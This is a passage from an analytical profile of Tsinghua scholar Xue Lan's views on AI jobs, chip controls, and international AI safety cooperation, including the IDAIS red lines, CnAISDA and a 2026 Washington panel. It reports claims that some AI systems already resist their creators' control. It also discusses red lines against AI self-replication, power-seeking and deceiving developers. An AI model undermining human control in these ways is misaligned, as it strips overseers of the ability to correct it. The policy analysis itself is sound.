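Evidence from particular workplaces would test the theory better than the history of the car does. I-AIIG lists one relevant study, which evaluates how rule-based and machine-learning automated responders affect citizens' decisions to contact the government. The listing gives neither the sample nor the result, so readers cannot tell from it whether either type makes people more willing to get in touch.

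Xue's speeches describe how he expects AI to affect jobs but give no estimates. In 2024 he warned that changes in the labour force could widen income gaps and the digital divide. In 2026 he added, citing the anthropologist Alan Macfarlane, that earlier technologies mostly affected manual workers, while AI may replace some professional work. He wants organisations to divide tasks according to what people and machines each do well, and to leave the final decision with people. Leaving the final decision with people could conflict with the redesign he recommends, because a company that must keep a person in charge of every decision loses some of the speed it bought the system to gain.

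Xue has better evidence for his claims about public attitudes, which he supports with the 14th national survey of Chinese citizens' scientific literacy. It found people broadly positive about AI. Those with more education or more digital jobs knew more about it and viewed it more favorably, while older people knew less but were still optimistic. Xue considers this goodwill an advantage for China and wants to teach the whole population about AI. But trust helps adoption only as long as the products are trustworthy, and people who are optimistic about AI but know little about it may quickly change their minds.

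### Industrial policy and American chips

China's State Council has issued an "AI Plus" plan to spread AI across the economy, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*. The plan's name recalls the "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015. Liang Zheng of I-AIIG wants the state to lower the cost of adoption by opening up real settings where companies can apply AI and paying moderate subsidies, according to GMT8 Press' *Tsinghua University's Liang Zheng* (2026).

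CISTP studied industrial policy in 2018 by analysing large numbers of policy documents. According to CNAS, it found that Made in China 2025, the national plan to upgrade manufacturing and depend less on foreign technology, was the most important policy behind regional governments' plans for AI. Priorities differed by region. Synced reported that Guangdong concentrated on manufacturing and robotics, while Jiangsu favoured infrastructure and cloud computing.

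The school's specialist in this area is Chen Ling, an associate professor who studies how policy is made and how the state promotes high-tech industries. A Georgetown University profile of her also lists her as vice director of the school's Center for Industrial Development and Environmental Governance, but mentions no work specifically on AI.

In the April 2024 speech, Xue said China had more than 130 large language models, but many were shells built around foreign open-source models or combinations of several such models, with little originality. He thought the gap with the United States had widened. He blamed poor data, which companies saw no profit in cleaning, and impatient investors, who worried among other things that the government would change its policies on capital markets. He also criticised the habit of moving from academic research to engineering to products in sequence, and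 said the three should develop together.

DeepSeek's success less than a year later made Xue's remark about shells look dated, but his complaint about chips has stayed relevant for longer. He said that China's computing power was being "choked" because the United States had banned the sale of Nvidia's A100 and H100 processors to China. American officials called their approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies, but Xue questioned what counted as a small yard.

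The controls still had an effect in 2026. Chinese practitioners described Huawei's AI chips as about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Developers of the most advanced models still relied largely on foreign chips, which they accessed through partners abroad. Huawei linked 8,192 of its chips into one system to make up for their weaker performance, an approach Asia Society calls expensive but viable.

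But the weakness predated the controls, since CISTP had listed hardware among China's shortcomings in 2018. That year Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told senior legislators that China needed an "independent and controllable" system of its own, citing the American ban on sales to the telecoms company ZTE. In proposing remedies in 2024, Xue put more emphasis on openness. He wanted fair competition among private, state-owned and foreign companies, and more effort to attract the world's best researchers.

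Xue's 2026 speech also has an obvious appeal for a country short of chips, because if the next stage of competition is between whole sociotechnical systems, China can hope to win with weaker processors, helped by its factories and a public that likes AI. He calls building such a system a foundation for China's move from following technology to shaping it. But he also lists computing infrastructure among the things the winners will need, and says that a country missing any of the main elements would struggle to stay competitive.

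## Extreme AI risk and international cooperation

Xue describes AI adoption as a contest between countries, but he argues for cooperation on AI's gravest risks, above all between China and the United States.

He divided the risks into three classes in an interview that People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published at the end of July 2026 and Pekingnology (2026) translated. People may misuse AI, they may lose control of it, and its spread may have systemic effects on society. Loss of control worries him most. He thinks misuse and loss of control have already begun to appear, while the systemic effects are only starting because society has not yet adopted AI on a large scale.

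He gave no example of lost control. He may have been thinking of the evidence behind a statement he had signed in Shanghai a year earlier, whose signatories wrote that some AI systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' attempts to control them.

Xue told his interviewer that humans are not AI's masters and that AI must never become theirs. He accepted the popular term "partnership" for the relationship but insisted that humanity must keep ultimate control, and he expected people to argue about this. If humans can always overrule AI, it is a subordinate rather than a partner, so the term adds little to his position.

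Without prompting, he added that more and more people in the industry were asking whether to pause. When the interviewer asked if a pause could work, he raised a more specific fear, that AI might improve itself in a continuous cycle without human engineers and nobody could then know how capable it would become. "That is a stage that must be avoided," he said. He did not explain who would detect that a company had reached this stage or who would make the company stop.

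Agile governance offers little help with accidents that nobody can reverse. In a March 2024 interview with the magazine China Newsweek, Xue had suggested that because countries share an obvious interest in preventing loss of control, they might agree on a few safety "bottom lines", much as they have global rules for civil aviation. Each country could govern the ordinary risks of AI at home. He also wanted to ban military uses of AI. In its newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*, Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, described his remarks that month as probably his strongest so far. The aviation comparison is imperfect because aviation authorities learned much of what they know by investigating crashes.

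Xue's work on SARS and H1N1 seems to have influenced his thinking about sudden catastrophe less than one might expect. It doesn't come up in the July interview, and he mentioned neither outbreak when Senator Sanders asked him in April 2026 how the world's response to AI compared with its response to pandemics. The closest link is a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI, which his institute, I-AIIG, hosted with Concordia AI, Carnegie and others in Shanghai in July 2025.

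### What Xue has signed

In May 2024, the journal *Science* published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", whose co-authors included Xue, his Tsinghua colleague Andrew Yao and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The article warned of large-scale misuse and of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". It called for more technical safety research and for governance that adapts as AI advances.

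He has also taken part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements. Yao, Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua convened the first in October 2023. The table draws on the organisers' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, and later reports for Shanghai and London.

| Meeting | What the signatories wanted | Did Xue sign? |
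|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance | Not listed |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines for AI development | Yes |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, proof of safety from developers, research on verification | Yes |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurance from developers, red lines that others can verify, AI that is safe by design | Yes |
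| London, April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Unconfirmed |

Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) names Xue among the Shanghai signatories, along with its chief executive, Brian Tse. The text of Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang but not Xue.

The Beijing statement is the most concrete of those he certainly signed. Its red lines are limits that no AI system should cross:

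- An AI system should not be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024) quotes the full wording, which also covers building new systems of similar or greater ability.
- It should not act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- It should not help anyone develop weapons of mass destruction, including biological and chemical weapons.
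- It should not carry out cyberattacks.
- It should not deceive its creators.

The red line against deception protects the other four, because a system that can mislead its testers may pass every other test. The red line against self-improvement requires "approval and assistance", but a company could satisfy that wording by having engineers sign off on changes they had no time to understand. In July 2026 Xue spoke only of a process with no engineers in it, a standard that is even easier to meet.

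To enforce the red lines, the signatories wanted governments to register training runs above a certain size, and researchers to develop tests for each dangerous ability. They also called for more than a third of spending on AI research and development to go to safety. The 24 signatories included Zhang Peng of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but their signatures did not bind either company. The next day the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to the organisers.

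Two years later, developers seem to have crossed at least one of the lines. The London signatories wrote that some frontier systems could now carry out offensive cyber operations that had once taken specialists weeks. They expected people with minimal resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to the full text in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). They asked governments and developers to set capability thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay, and to put these in a legal compact as well as voluntary promises. This proposal is more enforceable than the Beijing red line on cyberattacks but more modest, since it accepts that companies will build systems capable of them.

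Xue led the drafting of a paper on AI safety as a global public good, which several Chinese institutions published in July 2024. The IDAIS signatories adopted the same phrase in Venice two months later. In economics, a public good benefits people whether or not they have paid for it, so everyone is tempted to let others pay. If a safety technique developed in Beijing prevents a disaster, Americans benefit too, which gives governments a reason to share the cost. The argument is weaker for research that makes AI both safer and more capable. American officials hesitate to work with China on safety partly because they fear improving a rival's dual-use technology.

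The most radical document is the statement on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, released in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely. Xue's fellow committee member Zeng Yi spoke at the Sanders panel as if he, Xue and the institute's founder, Max Tegmark, had all backed the statement. The institute's newsletter lists Yao but not Xue among the statement's prominent signatories, though it includes only a few of the almost 65,000 people who signed. Xue probably did sign, since he was on the panel with Zeng.

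He has also joined the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a report on safety research whose principles include human oversight and the ability to interrupt a running system. Bengio, Tegmark, Yao and Tse are also on the committee. The same people repeatedly take part in these efforts, so the many joint statements are weaker evidence of wide agreement than they seem.

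### China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

After Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023, Chinese researchers began to want one of their own. This led to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted in February 2025 at an event that I-AIIG and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted alongside the Paris AI summit. The Carnegie study *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs its origins from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents.

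CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research organisations under the industry ministry. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. At the time of the study it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had more than 100 employees and £50 million a year. Some of its members test AI models for dangerous abilities, but CnAISDA itself does not.

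Its main job is to represent China abroad. Its website existed only in English. The English name puts "safety" before "development", while the Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues think the network form suited the government, which did not have to choose between rival institutions. The network form also let China work with other countries' safety institutes outside the UN, although China usually prefers to work within the UN.

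The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris proposed more than the organization had the resources to do, including early warning thresholds for AI that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks" and means to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. But many of China's leading developers publish their models for anyone to download, and nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who became CnAISDA's public champion, defended open models against Bengio's warnings by arguing that more people can find their faults. Xue also supports open-source development, but neither has explained how to curb a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

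Singer and colleagues see signs that the group influences China's leaders. The Politburo held a study session on AI in April 2025, only its second on the subject. The official account warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. A month earlier, the Chinese ambassador in Washington had compared the development of AI to opening Pandora's box.

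This evidence rests mostly on timing. In July 2024, seven months before CnAISDA's launch in Paris, the party had already set a goal of creating a system for supervising AI safety, though several of CnAISDA's founders were active by then. The expert who briefed the Politburo was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University who, according to Concordia AI, had not previously spoken in public about the safety of frontier AI. At a conference that July, he warned that AI in charge of its own training could move beyond human control. His warning shows that concern about extreme risk had spread beyond the Tsinghua circle, which makes it harder to credit that circle with the leadership's change of tone.

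According to the study, the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions, and the group's concerns are a minority position in a country preoccupied with economic growth. The study proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 as an early test of the group's influence at home.

CnAISDA organised a three-hour plenary there, the conference's first main session to focus on AI safety. Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, told the audience that CnAISDA had been founded "with the support of the government". No official had said so publicly before, and his statement fits a guess in the Carnegie study that the commission sponsored the network.

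The session also produced updated voluntary safety commitments, and five companies joined the original 17 signatories. The companies promised to take part in international exchanges on risk and to assess more carefully how people might abuse AI in high-risk settings. But the new text dropped references to AI agents and robots, and did not define the frontier risks that companies were supposed to prevent. An accompanying website described 43 safety practices, which Concordia AI found too generic to reveal much about any one company. By the Carnegie test, CnAISDA had gained attention and more signatories, but had not created any new obligation that a regulator could enforce.

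### The United Nations, WAICO and developing countries

Xue wants the UN at the centre of global AI governance. He told People's Daily that its 193 member states give it the power to bring countries together and the legitimacy to set rules, and that countries that refuse to follow those rules will face moral condemnation. According to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Professor Xue Lan Addresses UN Global Dialogue Consultation on AI Governance* (2026), he argued at a UN consultation in March 2026 that controlling risk and promoting development are parts of the same agenda. He also wanted national rule systems to work together.

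Moral condemnation is a weak sanction against a government that thinks its security depends on AI. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which Xue signed in Venice, went further by proposing an international body that could in time set standards and verify compliance. Countries might then open their markets only to those that met the standards. Xue did not mention such penalties in the July interview.

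Xue defended the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an international body that China initiated. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the 2025 Shanghai conference, with a provisional headquarters in that city. Xue called it "a complete misconception" that WAICO might replace the UN in some areas. He said the UN supplies the authority and WAICO helps put ideas into practice. WAICO's three original goals were to share innovation, to narrow the gap between countries with AI and those without it, and to coordinate governance. Preventing loss of control would have to fit under the third goal, and the first announcement gave no details.

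Developing countries are central to this plan. Xue's interviewer noted that 29 countries, mostly from the Global South, had responded to China's initiative, and asked whether they could do much to lead the technology. Xue conceded that perhaps only China and the United States can afford to build the largest models. But he argued that every country can find uses for them, and that new uses are innovations too. Chinese companies would gain customers abroad and bring useful ideas home. This is a reasonable case for trade and aid, but it is much less relevant to controlling extreme risk, which depends mainly on what a few companies in two countries do.

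Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy has also long held talks on AI and national security with American think tanks, including the Brookings Institution. The participants can discuss subjects that officials are not ready to negotiate, though they cannot commit their governments to anything.

### The Sanders panel

Xue put his case to an American audience on 29 April 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion in Washington on the existential risks of AI. Xue and Zeng joined by video from China. Tegmark and David Krueger of the University of Montreal also spoke.

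Sanders asked whether countries had cooperated effectively against the threat. "So far, not enough and not very effective," Xue replied. He said the AI summits, UN bodies and many bilateral efforts were fragmented, and gave three causes: people are uncertain about the risks, the technology changes faster than governance, and geopolitical rivalry keeps the major AI powers apart.

He said that people should first drop the "inaccurate narrative" of an AI race between the United States and China. The leading companies come from those two countries today, but a disruptive invention could bring others to the front. He thinks the real competition is among companies everywhere to build models that are both good and safe. Three months later he told People's Daily that perhaps only China and the United States had the resources to compete at the frontier, which rather undermines the argument. Even if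 the competition is among companies, governments may care a great deal about which country those companies belong to.

His better argument was that rivals can share interests. "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe," he said, and he proposed that the two countries find "safe zones" for cooperation. In the transcript, published as Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), these zones include safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) adds shared systems for monitoring risk. He also asked the two countries to help poorer ones build their own capacity, because he feared a world in which only a few countries and companies have the most powerful tools.

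American critics objected to both the guests and the idea of cooperation. Pekingnology reported that Fox News accused Sanders of "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials" and that a Washington Post editorial called his vision of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard.

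The word "officials" overstates the power of Xue's advisory posts, though an American listener has good reason to take them into account. Bessent's objection is harder to answer, because a shared interest in avoiding disaster does not determine who writes the standards, and whoever writes them may well favour their own companies. The objection is much weaker against an emergency hotline or an agreed way of reporting accidents, which either country could use without adopting the other's rules.

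### How closely Xue follows Beijing

Xue shares Beijing's position on international institutions. He supports the UN, WAICO and help for the Global South in much the same terms as Chinese diplomats, and in the interview with the People's Daily, the party's newspaper, he praised Xi Jinping's "vision and foresight". He also adapts his message to his audience. In Washington he stressed what China and the United States had in common, but in the People's Daily he said there was little reason to expect more from the United States at present.

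At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, President Xi also called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and to keep AI always under human control, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research institute. Xue's interview appeared after that speech, so his words there were politically safe to publish. But he was not simply repeating Xi, since his committee had written the same requirement into its ethical norms in 2021 and he had signed the Beijing red lines in 2024.

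Xue goes beyond the official line when he endorses specific restrictions. Beijing has not adopted the red lines proposal to register large training runs or endorsed a ban on superintelligence. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. In September 2026, when the head of the American company Anthropic proposed a coordinated slowdown, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", according to Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). Two months earlier, Xue had raised the question of a pause in the party's newspaper and described the worry behind it with some sympathy, but he did not endorse one.

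He also criticises the state more cautiously than industry. In 2024 he openly criticised Chinese AI companies and their investors, but at the Sanders panel he admitted only that China's regulation of AI still had "weaknesses and problems here and there", without naming any.

Later that September, Xi and President Trump met in Washington. According to the White House, they agreed to set up a regular dialogue on superintelligence, with a meeting due by November, and to create a channel for communicating about incidents. The agreement is close to the safe zone Xue had proposed in April, although there is no public evidence connecting it to him. Neither government agreed to slow down, and Trump said afterwards that he still intended to outpace China.
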